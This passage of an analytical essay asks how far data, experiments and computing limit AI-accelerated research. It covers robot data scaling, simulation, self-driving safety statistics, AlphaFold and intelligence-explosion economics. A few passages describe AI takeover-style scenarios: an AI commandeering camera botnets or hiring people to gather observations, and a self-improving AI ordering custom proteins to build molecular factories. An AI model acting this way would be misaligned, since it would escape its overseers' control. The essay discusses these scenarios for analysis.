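Generalist reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that robotics is "no longer limited by data". Its models with 1 billion parameters stopped improving as training went on, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving. The two findings are compatible, because a small model trained on 270,000 hours of data can be short of capacity while a larger one trained on 20,000 hours is short of data. But Generalist's claim goes too far, since its own fitted curve predicts that large models would still improve with more data.

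Several groups have found that performance rises by a roughly constant amount with each tenfold increase in hours of training data. In *Open-HumanWAM* (2026), success on a set of simulated tasks rose from 71.2 per cent with 100 hours of first-person video to 80.0 per cent with 10,000, about 4.4 points for each tenfold increase. A model with no such video already scored 69.5 per cent. *EgoScale* (2026) reports that prediction error falls almost perfectly linearly with the logarithm of hours, though this result is based on five amounts of data between 1,000 and 20,000 hours.

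DYNA-2 covers the widest range. According to topicqueue, its average score on 14 tasks was 20 per cent with 1,000 hours, 28 per cent with 10,000, 45 per cent with 100,000 and 53 per cent with a million. The average gain was about 11 points per tenfold increase in hours. If the trend continued, a score of 90 per cent would take more than 2 billion hours, over twice Goldberg's 100,000 years. Individual tasks can improve more abruptly than the average. The robot never turned a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours, but succeeded 90 per cent of the time with a million.

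Dyna Robotics (2026) advertised an increase from 20 per cent to between 80 and 90 per cent. According to topicqueue, that increase comes from a single manufacturing task. The company designed, ran and scored the tests itself. In a separate test, 27 of the 39 tasks come from a public collection, so outsiders could check part of the result.

A large data set collected from people can greatly reduce the robot data needed for each new task. Generalist's *GEN-1* reports an average success rate of 99 per cent on selected tasks, such as folding boxes, after about one hour of robot data per task. Models trained from scratch averaged 19 per cent. Generalist's earlier model averaged 64 per cent, but the improvement does not measure the value of extra data alone, because the company also changed its training methods and used more computing power. The company says some tasks it tried did not reach 99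 per cent.

### Training and testing in simulation

An accurate enough simulator would make most of this work unnecessary. Goldberg accepts that simulation works for flying, walking and even backflips, but calls it "notoriously unreliable" for handling objects. Grip depends on friction and on how surfaces bend slightly where they touch, and an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

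*MolmoB0T* (2026) challenges this view. It describes a model, MolmoBot, trained on 1.7 million demonstrations generated in simulated rooms, without any data from real robots. The simulations varied widely in lighting, textures, friction and camera position, so that a real room would look to the model like one more variation. In 120 real trials of picking up and placing objects, MolmoBot succeeded 79.2 per cent of the time, compared with 39.2 per cent for π₀.₅, a leading model trained on more than 10,000 hours of real data.

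Part of that 40-point lead comes from MolmoBot's model design rather than the simulated data. Most of the lead disappeared when an older, simpler design was trained on the same data, scoring only 46.5 per cent. MolmoBot's result still shows that simulated practice can be enough for simple handling of rigid objects. Simulated practice was less successful with doors, where a robot opened 2 of 9, although hardware faults contributed to the failures.

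In *GAUGE*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) filmed real objects with motion-capture cameras and recreated the same scenes in three widely used simulators. They divided each simulator's error by the typical difference between one real trial and the average of 20 real trials. A ratio of 1 or less means the simulated motion was at least as close to the average as a typical real trial.

| Motion | Best simulator | Worst simulator |
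|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Soft foam twisting | 10.9 | 17.1 |
| Rubber ball bouncing | 15.6 | 22.7 |
| Satin cloth moving fast | 8.5 | 128 |

The simulators used measured values for properties such as friction and stiffness, but otherwise kept their default settings. Careful tuning might reduce the errors but would take more real measurements. Models that generate video instead of calculating forces did worse on basic physics. In the best of them, a falling ball accelerated at 1.84 metres per second squared instead of 9.81.

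Physical errors matter less when a robot learns movements it can correct as it goes. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI's S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) reports Skild AI's claim that its robots played football on a real pitch after more than 140 years of simulated games against themselves. The training began with drills that used human movements as a reference, whereas AlphaZero started from the rules alone.

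Simulators have also begun to replace some real tests. A real trial needs a robot, a room, and often a person to reset the objects and judge the result. *X2Real* (2026) describes such testing as limited by the number of robots and test sites. In *RoboWorld* (2026), a learned simulator generates a picture, the robot's control program chooses an action based on it, and the simulator generates the next picture. A language model then judges the outcome. Testing eight programs this way took 100 hours on one processor, and their scores had a correlation of 0.989 with their scores in real trials, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship.

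A high correlation means that the simulator ranks programs well, even if it scores them all too high. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports strong correlations on four tasks, with slightly higher scores in simulation. A ranking is often all a developer needs to decide which of several programs to try on a real robot. But the correlation may not hold for later programs. *PolaRiS* (2025) notes that an earlier simulated test, which had predicted real results well, no longer does so for recent general-purpose models. *PolaRiS* restored the correlation by building simulated scenes from real ones. Developers therefore still need real trials, though they can run fewer of them.

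### How many miles prove a car safe

Self-driving cars had a head start on household robots, and their developers have relied heavily on simulation. By about 2021, the robot-taxi company Waymo had reported over 20 million miles on public roads and 20 billion in simulation.

To show that a car is safe, a company has to observe events that are very rare. Suppose accidents of some kind happen independently at a rate of λ per mile. The probability of driving *m* miles without one is e^(−λ*m*). To rule out a rate as high as λ with 95 per cent confidence, this probability must be at most 0.05, which requires

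*m* ≥ ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, applied this to American accident rates. They imagined 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

| Event | Human drivers' rate per 100 million miles | Miles needed without one | Time for 100 cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 12.5 years |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 2 months |
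| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 1 month |

These distances would only show that the cars are no worse than human drivers. To show that they cause at most half as many deaths, a company would need to drive them twice as far without a death. A single death during the test would raise the distance needed to show that they match human drivers from 275 million to about 435 million miles.

A large fleet can collect the miles much faster than 100 cars can. Waymo's cars had driven 96 million miles without a human driver by June 2025 and 127 million by September. At that pace they would pass 275 million late in 2026. But the comparison is imperfect, because city streets and motorways have different accident rates, and because the cars' software keeps changing, which makes miles driven with an older version weaker evidence about a new one.

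Developers cannot simply add simulated miles to the total. An accident rate combines how often each dangerous situation arises with how often the car crashes in it. Suppose a simulation assumes that a child runs out from behind a van once in a million miles, and the car hits the child in 1 per cent of simulated cases. The expected rate is one such accident per 100 million miles. If children really run out three times as often, the true rate is three times as high, and further simulation with the same assumption will not reveal the error. Simulation can estimate the 1 per cent much more cheaply and safely than real driving, although that figure also depends on how well the simulator models the child and the brakes. The error that remains however many miles are simulated is the quantity *b* from the theatre example.

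Real driving is therefore most valuable for finding out which situations occur and how often. A developer can then turn one near miss into thousands of simulated variations.

### Fifty years of protein structures

In 2020 DeepMind's program AlphaFold 2 largely solved the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence of amino acids, the small molecules that link to form the protein. Its typical error in an international test was about one ten-billionth of a metre, which is less than the width of an atom and about a third of the error of the next best method.

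AlphaFold learned from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that opened in 1971 with seven structures and held about 170,000 by 2020. To add a structure, scientists usually have to produce a pure protein, crystallise it and measure how the crystals scatter X-rays, which can take months or years. Max Perutz began work on haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in blood, in 1937 and published its structure in 1960. At a commonly quoted average of $100,000 a structure, replacing the archive would cost about $17 billion.

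Training the main model took about 11 days on 128 processor cores. It used structures that the archive had released by April 2018 and much larger databases of protein sequences without known structures. DeepMind also used an early version to predict structures for about 350,000 further sequences, and added the highest-confidence predictions to the training data. These added structures were computed rather than measured, and they made the final model more accurate.

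Once the archive existed, observations were no longer the main obstacle to this task. DeepMind got much more out of data that anyone could download by improving its method. Its first version of AlphaFold, two years earlier, had used nearly as many structures as AlphaFold 2 but scored below 60 out of 100 on the hardest proteins, where AlphaFold 2 scored 87. Another group later built a free copy, OpenFold, and found that it stayed surprisingly accurate when trained on only a small part of the archive.

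AlphaFold depended on earlier laboratory work because it learned from known protein structures. Its predictions are best for what the archive mostly contains, one stable shape per protein. It is much less reliable at predicting how a single mutation changes a protein or how a protein moves between shapes.

### Predicting how cells respond

Biologists would like similar programs to predict how a cell reacts to a drug or a genetic change. They can switch a gene on or off and measure the activity of thousands of other genes in each cell. Several groups trained large models on data from tens of millions of cells, hoping to predict the results of experiments that nobody had done.

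Constantin Ahlmann-Eltze, Wolfgang Huber and Simon Anders tested seven such models in 2025 against deliberately simple methods. One test used an experiment that had switched on 100 genes one at a time and 124 pairs of genes together. The models were trained on the results for all the single genes and half the pairs, and had to predict the results for the remaining pairs. The simple method added the separate effects of the two genes. If switching on one gene raises a third gene's activity by 2 units and switching on the other lowers it by 0.5, the method predicts a rise of 1.5 for the pair. None of the seven models predicted the results better than this method.

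When the models had to predict the effect of a gene that was missing from their training experiments, the simple method of predicting the average response to all the other genes was also about as accurate.

The same study contains evidence that the models had the wrong kind of data. Training on an atlas of undisturbed cells helped only slightly, while training on other experiments that disturbed genes helped more. Data from undisturbed cells are like the farmer's photographs of the lamp and the hen. They show which genes tend to be active together, but usually not what would happen if somebody switched one off.

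Other researchers blame the way the models are scored. Henry Miller and colleagues argued later in 2025 that common measures of success give too much credit for predicting the average response, because most genes hardly react to any one disturbance. Using measures that reward predicting each gene's specific effects, they found that some deep-learning models beat uninformative predictions. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, also reported gains that year from a model trained on over 100 million disturbed cells. These findings suggest that better methods may help, as well as better data.

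Laboratories cannot collect every relevant observation. People have about 20,000 genes that encode proteins, which makes 200 million pairs. Testing each pair in 100 types of cell would take 20 billion experiments, even without varying the dose or the time of measurement. A useful model therefore has to generalise from a small share of the possible experiments. Protein structure was easier to predict because evolution had left related sequences in many species, and laboratories had spent decades measuring the structures themselves.

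### What automated laboratories have sped up

If more experiments would help, robots can run them. In 2020 a group at the University of Liverpool reported that a mobile robot had run 688 experiments in eight days, working through the night with ordinary laboratory instruments. A program chose each batch from earlier results. The robot found a mixture of chemicals that produced hydrogen about six times as fast as the mixtures it started with.

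Choosing experiments better can save more than handling them faster. In a 2025 review of published comparisons, Adedire Adesiji and colleagues found that programs that choose experiments typically needed about a sixth as many as simpler strategies, such as choosing at random, to reach the same result. Computing therefore typically replaced about five-sixths of the experiments, though the saving varied widely and a skilled chemist would be harder to beat than random choice.

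In 2025 a group at North Carolina State University reported collecting at least ten times as much data as earlier systems in which chemicals react while flowing through a tube. Those systems waited for each reaction to finish before measuring it. The new one changed the mixture continuously and took a measurement every half second. The reactions were no faster, but the laboratory got twenty measurements during a ten-second reaction instead of one.

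OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced in February 2026 that a language model had directed more than 36,000 tests of mixtures for making proteins outside living cells. They said the model reduced the cost of the protein by 40 per cent. The tests took only six rounds because robots ran thousands in parallel, and the model used the results of each round to plan the next.

Robots can speed up experiments, but a laboratory can't make full use of the results if its analysis is poor. In 2023 the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that its automated A-Lab had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. Robert Palgrave, Leslie Schoop and colleagues reanalysed the measurements and concluded that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. Many of the products were probably known compounds that the software had misidentified.

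The time an experiment takes limits how much automation can help. Suppose a reaction takes 10 hours, and a chemist needs another 14 to prepare it, analyse the result and choose what to try next. A robot that does the chemist's part in one hour shortens the cycle from 24 hours to 11, making it 2.2 times as fast. Doing that part instantly would only raise this to 2.4 times. Further gains would require a quicker reaction, fewer cycles, or useful measurements before the reaction ends.

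### Multiplying sensors

The 2015 commenter who imagined a botnet of security cameras thought that an AI might escape a fixed supply of observations by adding sensors. The robot companies have shown that the supply can grow quickly. In a year, mainly by giving people cheap devices, they collected far more hours of data than roboticists had gathered by remote operation. An AI with money could do the same by hiring people, without needing a body.

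More sensors can also shorten the time needed to measure how often something happens. In 2020 the trial of the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine enrolled about 43,000 people and recorded 170 cases of Covid-19 in under four months, enough to show that the vaccine worked. With a tenth as many volunteers and the same infection rate, the trial would have taken roughly ten times as long to reach 170 cases. A larger fleet of cars shortens a safety test for the same reason.

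The method fails when the effect takes time to appear. No number of volunteers could have shown in 2020 how much protection remained two years after vaccination. A thousand five-year drug trials can run at the same time, but they still take five years.

Researchers sometimes shorten the wait by measuring an early sign instead of the final outcome, such as the size of a tumour instead of the length of a patient's life. With more computing power, they might find better early signs in old medical records. But somebody has to check that the sign predicts the outcome under the new treatment, and a mistake can be fatal. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, a known warning sign of sudden death. When a trial compared the drugs with a placebo, patients taking either of two of the drugs died at more than twice the rate of those taking the placebo.

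An AI could begin with existing sensors and archives, where processing may well be the main limit. In 2017 Christopher Shallue and Andrew Vanderburg trained a neural network to look for planets in measurements that the Kepler space telescope had recorded by 2013. The network found the faint signal of an eighth planet around the star Kepler-90, without any new observations of the star.

Software can give existing sensors new uses. Google uses the motion sensors in Android phones to detect earthquakes, which turns a huge number of phones into a rough network of seismometers without anyone installing new hardware. A capable AI might find many more such uses, but they would still depend on the physical effect being strong enough at the sensor to affect its readings.

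For some questions, no existing sensor is good enough. Einstein predicted gravitational waves in 1916, but they stretch and squeeze objects by so little that nobody detected them directly until 2015. The LIGO observatory, whose construction began in 1994, detected them with two instruments, each with arms four kilometres long, that could register a change in length of less than a thousandth of the width of a proton. No computer could have found the waves in ordinary video footage, however much of it there was. A better designer might have planned LIGO sooner or needed fewer improvements, but people would still have had to build it and then wait for waves from two colliding black holes to reach Earth.

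## Models and forecasts of research speed

How much research as a whole could speed up depends partly on how much of its time is spent on work that a better mind could do faster, such as designing LIGO, rather than on waiting that a better mind could not shorten. Nobody has observed research with vastly more thinking and the same experiments, so the estimates come from models and argument.

### The waiting-time bound

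Suppose a project takes ten years, and its researchers spend two of them waiting for experiments that nothing can shorten. If they did everything else instantly, the project would still take two years, so it can go at most five times as fast. In general, if a fraction *f* of the time is unavoidable waiting and the rest goes *s* times as fast,

speed-up = 1 / (*f* + (1 − *f*)/*s*)

which never exceeds 1/*f*. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who in 1967 made the same argument about dividing a program among several processors.

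| Share of time spent waiting | Everything else 10 times as fast | Everything else 100 times as fast | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |
| 20% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |

The share of research time that faster thinking could save depends on where one starts counting. In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine 11 months later, and manufacturing, trials and review took up nearly all of that time. Designing the vaccine instantly would have saved less than 1 per cent of the total. But the design relied on decades of earlier research into messenger RNA and related viruses, and better thinking might have shortened that research a good deal.

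Researchers can also change the share. If the result of one test determines which of ten others should come next, a laboratory with enough money can run all eleven at once and save a round of waiting. Better analysis might also make some tests unnecessary.

### Fewer experiments

Yudkowsky expects better inference to reduce the number of experiments a project needs, and his *That Alien Message* portrays minds that learn a great deal from very few observations. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), he adds that a rational system will try to get round an obstacle or reorganise its work to avoid it. There is some small-scale evidence that fewer experiments can be enough, as the programs in Adesiji's review typically needed about a sixth as many as simpler strategies did. A similar reduction in the ten-year project would cut the two years of waiting to four months and raise the limit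 on the speed-up from 5 times to 30.

Yudkowsky's fast scenario involves very little waiting. An AI that has improved itself works out how to predict protein structures, then emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver custom proteins within 72 hours. It uses these proteins to build molecular factories, and the factories to build faster processors. AlphaFold, which does not improve itself, has since largely solved the first step. How long the other steps would take depends on how many designs fail. Ten rounds of 72 hours take a month, while a thousand in sequence take more than eight years.

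Engineers disagree about how often a new technology needs such repeated trials, and there are historical examples on both sides. In 1942 Enrico Fermi correctly calculated that the first nuclear reactor would sustain a chain reaction once it had between 56 and 57 layers, but his team had already taken measurements on about 30 smaller piles. Three years later the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested the complete design, but it tested the more complicated plutonium bomb before using it.

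Calculation replaced a full trial in these cases because people had measured the parts and understood how they would interact. Sceptics of the fast scenario can reply that nobody has such measurements for molecular factories. The best answer is that a designer can trade some performance for predictability, as the makers of the uranium bomb did when they chose a wasteful but simple mechanism. That works only if a predictable design exists, and nobody knows whether one exists for molecular factories.

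### Ten times as fast

In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei asks how much an extra unit of intelligence adds when other things are also scarce, which he calls the marginal returns to intelligence. He accepts that experiments on cells and animals take time and that more intelligence cannot replace missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. He still expects that AI could fit the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10 years. By the waiting-time bound, a tenfold speed-up is possible only if unavoidable waiting makes up no more than a tenth of the time the research would otherwise take.

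Amodei thinks that a small number of discoveries drive most progress in biology and that people often make them later than they could have. Scientists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial defence system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to turn it into a now common method of editing genes. If there had been more good researchers, someone might have noticed the opportunity sooner.

But some of those 25 years were spent gathering data. In the early 2000s, the microbiologist Francisco Mojica searched databases that had hardly existed in the 1980s and found that parts of the CRISPR sequences matched viruses. Amodei can answer that a better mind would have known which sequences to look for, and that researchers can use intelligence to invent faster kinds of experiment. This is plausible, but the length of the delay does not show how many of those years were avoidable.

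Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, expect slower change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful applications and the adoption of those applications as separate processes. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to reorganise production. Applications in which mistakes are dangerous also have to improve through cautious real-world use, as self-driving cars have.

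Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest for hospitals, factories and governments, and weaker for a company that uses AI to do research inside its own data centres, because such a company hardly depends on adoption by others. They can reply that faster research on AI methods does not necessarily produce applications that work outside the laboratory.

Sotala finds that practice without feedback does little to make people experts. He cites a 1992 comparison of professions that lists weather forecasters, test pilots and chess masters among the good performers, and parole officers, court judges and stockbrokers among the poor ones. Weather forecasters face similar tasks every day and soon learn whether they were right, while an intelligence analyst may never find out. An AI that had to learn from its own results would face the same delay in fields where feedback is slow.

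Even so, Sotala concludes that nobody has established a useful minimum time for reaching superhuman ability, and that AI systems might become dominant within days or weeks. His evidence about feedback makes this less likely for skills that depend on slow results, and the lack of a proven minimum does not make a short time probable. The best defence of his view is that an AI could get much of its feedback from simulations and old records, and that millions of copies could share what each learned. This defence is very strong for programming but weak for learning the long-term effects of drugs.

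### Thinking and experiments as inputs

The waiting-time bound treats the necessary experiments as fixed. Economists use a more flexible model, a production function, which gives output from the amounts of several inputs. Let *L* be the amount of thinking, *K* the number of experiments and *Y* the pace of progress, with all three equal to 1 at present. The simplest version with a firm limit is the harmonic mean:

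*Y* = 2 / (1/*L* + 1/*K*)

If thinking increases tenfold while experiments stay the same, *Y* is 2/(0.1 + 1), or 1.8. With unlimited thinking, 1/*L* falls to zero and *Y* approaches 2, so more thinking alone can't more than double the pace. This is the waiting-time bound with *f* equal to one half.

A more general formula lets thinking replace experiments more or less easily:

*Y* = (½*L*^ρ + ½*K*^ρ)^(1/ρ)

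Setting ρ to −1 gives the harmonic mean. Economists usually use the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), instead of ρ. It measures how readily a producer can replace one input with another. If the number of experiments is fixed, more thinking can raise the pace without limit unless σ is below 1. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates the limits for several values of ρ. The same formula also gives the pace before the limit is reached.

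| ρ | σ | Pace with 10 times the thinking | Pace with 1,000 times | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.50 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 2.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 2.8 | 10.4 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 3.0 | 17.6 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 3.2 | 31.6 | None |

The pace of research hardly depends on ρ when the amount of thinking increases tenfold, but depends almost entirely on it when the increase is a thousandfold. An early doubling of research speed would therefore be weak evidence about the pace later on.

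The limits also depend on giving each input a weight of one half. If experiments instead have a weight of two-thirds, the limit falls from 5.7 to 2.8 when ρ is −0.4, and from 32 to 7.6 when ρ is −0.2.

### An unmeasured number

The disagreement between optimists and sceptics depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which nobody has measured well for research. According to Forethought, estimates for other parts of the economy put ρ between −1.2 and −0.15, so the limit on research speed could be anywhere from less than 2 to about 100 times the present pace. One study of American manufacturing found an elasticity of 0.7, which implies a limit of roughly 5 or 6 times the present pace.

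Such studies typically compare ratios of labour to equipment that differ by only about a factor of two. When thinking doubles, the formula gives a pace of 1.33 if ρ is −1 and 1.41 if ρ is 0. Researchers would have to detect that small difference, then assume the formula still holds when thinking increases a thousandfold. The studies also compare numbers of workers, so they provide no evidence about workers who are much smarter or think much faster.

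*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses spending data in place of direct evidence about research in general. About 70 per cent of American spending on research and development goes on labour, so its model raises cognitive labour to the power of 0.7. Ten times as much cognitive labour then multiplies research effort by about 5, and a thousand times as much by about 126. But this model assumes that the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labour and other inputs is exactly 1. The spending share can be used to estimate how much a small increase in cognitive labour might help at present, but not whether a limit exists.

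The same work argues that fixed delays of a few years would postpone a surge in technology but not prevent it. This holds if projects can run at the same time, but when each project must wait for the one before it, as with the apple breeder's crosses, the delays add up.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the one direct attempt to measure whether computing and employees can replace each other in AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and looked at how the companies changed their research computing per employee as computing became cheaper relative to wages. A large response would suggest that the two can replace each other.

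Whitfill and Wu first estimated the elasticity at 2.58, which implies no limit. But the largest models also grew enormously over those years, so a realistic experiment needed far more computing. When they allowed for this, the estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in their model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity were zero, extra thinking would add nothing without extra experiments on models close in size to the largest.

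The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of the computing each company used to train its models. This in effect holds constant the number of near-frontier experiments, which is one of the inputs whose effect they wanted to estimate. Calculating the price of computing differently also lowered the first estimate from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold.

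### When the experiments are training runs

An experiment in AI research is usually a training run. Researchers change part of the method, train a model, and measure its loss or test scores. This requires no new data from outside the laboratory, so a company can run more experiments by buying more chips. A shortage of experimental results is then a shortage of computing power, and the limits on data and computing partly overlap.

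Computing power and data remain partly separate limits on AI research. A large training run can take weeks or months, and some runs depend on the results of earlier ones. Models also need new text, recordings and human judgements from the outside world. The researcher Beren Millidge argues that most progress in training methods has really been progress in data, such as better filtering of web pages. Other researchers think better methods mainly get more out of a given amount of data.

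Much of the debate concerns a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without additional chips. Thinking then becomes abundant while computing power for experiments stays fixed. Forethought, a research organisation, doubts that this limit would stop the acceleration early on, because if better software halves the computing power needed to train a model of given ability, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on such models.

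Sceptics reply that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better software does not increase their number. Forethought answers that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past ten years, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments has fallen, yet progress has not slowed. This is a fair point against the strictest version of the objection, but the number of researchers and total computing power both multiplied during those years, so we can't tell from this period what would happen if thinking increased but computing power did not.

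Forethought also considers a limit below ten times the present pace implausible, because clever researchers could run smaller experiments, stop unpromising ones early and make all the software more efficient. It puts ρ most probably between −0.2 and 0. At −0.2, the limit is 32 times the present pace if the weights are equal, but 7.6 times if experiments have a weight of two-thirds. The second limit is below ten, so Forethought's guess about ρ depends on its guess about the weights.

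Small experiments help only if their results carry over to large models. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reports that the improvements that help most at large scale are also the ones that take the most computing to find and check. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, give an extreme example of what this could mean. Let *A* be the quality of the methods and *T* the computing used for training, and suppose that

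capability = the smaller of *A* and *T*, multiplied by *T*

If *T* is fixed at 100, improving the methods from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Improving them further adds nothing until the developer has more computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also offer a less restrictive explanation, which is that developers may have found methods that suit large models because they expected to build them, and might have found other methods if their computing power had stayed fixed.

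### Whether progress can sustain its own acceleration

An AI that speeds up AI research will not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last. Yudkowsky compares the process to a nuclear chain reaction, which grows only if each neutron leads on average to more than one other. In Fermi's reactor the average was 1.0006, enough to double the reaction every two minutes.

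The corresponding number for research is the return, *r*, defined so that doubling the total research effort multiplies the efficiency of AI software by 2^*r*. Acceleration can sustain itself when *r* is above 1, if AI can do all the research and nothing else runs short. In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill (2025) estimated *r* from the growth in published papers. Their central estimates were 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models, both with wide ranges.

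These figures leave out the need for computing, which Ho and Whitfill estimate accounts for about two-thirds of research spending at an AI company. If the amount of computing stays fixed and the elasticity is 1, the returns fall to a third of their value, from 1.26 to 0.42 and from 1.89 to 0.63. Including computing therefore changes the likely outcome from accelerating progress to slowing progress, even though an elasticity of 1 sets no upper limit on the pace.

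In Cunningham and colleagues' model, acceleration sustains itself if the product of three quantities is above 1.

| Quantity | Their value |
|---|---|
| Return to research effort | About 1 |
| Response of research effort to AI capability | Almost no direct evidence |
| Response of AI capability to better methods | About 6.5 |

Capability is measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. For the product to exceed 1, the missing value must be more than 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point on the index would have to raise research productivity by more than about 15 per cent.

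To estimate the actual gain, they compare Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. Early coding tools had no clear benefit for engineers, but Anthropic staff later reported that a recent model made them about four times as productive. The sixteenth root of 4 is 1.09, so the gain was about 9 per cent a point. A gain of 15 per cent a point would have made staff about nine times as productive.

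Cunningham and colleagues conclude that present feedback loops are probably too weak to sustain acceleration but are getting stronger. They think the reported fourfold gain is very likely too high. The gain also applies only to the work of staff, which is one input to research. If computing makes up two-thirds of research, with an elasticity of 1, a fourfold gain for staff raises total research effort by a factor of only 1.6, or 3 per cent per point.

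Other inputs could change the result in the opposite direction. A return of about 1 assumes that methods become three times as efficient each year, but the same paper also lists an estimate of ten times a year. That rate would roughly double the return and lower the threshold to 7 per cent, which is below the 9 per cent from the staff survey but still above the 3 per cent. The average since early 2025 may also understate the gain from the newest models. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months.

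In July, METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a note by two of the researchers who wrote the paper (METR, 2026). They call the link from AI capability to faster research the most uncertain part of the model. They do not find the evidence for any particular bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

Acceleration could also stay narrow, with AI systems becoming much better at improving measurable features of AI software, such as its speed, without getting better as quickly at medicine or management. Cunningham and colleagues consider this more likely in the near term, a view that fits Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between methods and applications.

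The newest estimate, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing. It shows that both have to improve fast enough. If AI can do only some of the tasks, the people doing the rest limit the speed of the whole. If it can do nearly all of them but becomes no more efficient, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more and more tasks.

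Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the first kind of return and 1.07 for the second. Both must exceed 1 for acceleration to sustain itself. He drew 200,000 combinations of inputs from the range of published evidence, and acceleration sustained itself in 49 per cent of them. He says this figure is not the probability of an explosion, because the inputs are too uncertain and come from past AI development.

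The result also does not settle the dispute about experiments, because Tadepalli's model includes only the computing that runs the AI researchers, not the computing that experiments need. The model's elasticity, 0.61, comes from an existing economic model and describes how well one research task can replace another. In the simulations, learning the exact elasticity would remove only 2 per cent of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while learning the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45 per cent. Those shares could be very different in a model with a fixed supply of experiments.

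### Forecasts without the measurement

Davidson and Houlden, in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, think there is about a 60 per cent chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and a 20 per cent chance that it would compress more than ten. Forethought's essay on bottlenecks gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance that software improvements alone will have the same effect as a 100,000-fold increase in training computing power within a year.

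METR asked a different question in a small 2025 survey, whether growth in effective computing (actual computing multiplied by software efficiency) would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20 per cent chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments) 8 per cent. The respondents and Davidson and Houlden may disagree less than they appear to, since Davidson and Houlden start from AI research that is already automated, while the respondents also had to allow for automation coming late or not at all.

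Expert judgement is also less reliable about conditions the experts have never seen. Forethought cites eight AI researchers whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at the company. They know the work well, but none of them has seen a laboratory like that, so their guesses may combine real knowledge of what slows a project with the same assumptions about experiments that the models must test.

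Models can still show what each assumption implies. For example, a person who accepts equal weights and a ρ of −0.4 cannot also expect unlimited intelligence to make research 20 times as fast with the same experiments. Models can also identify which measurement would be most useful, but a model that omits a bottleneck gives no reason to measure it.

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, or at least asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing, or both. Doubling the researchers would show little about whether a limit exists, because the pace would be nearly the same either way. A thousandfold increase would make the difference clear. A laboratory could not hire that many people for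 one team, but it could use AI agents instead once they are good enough to replace its researchers.
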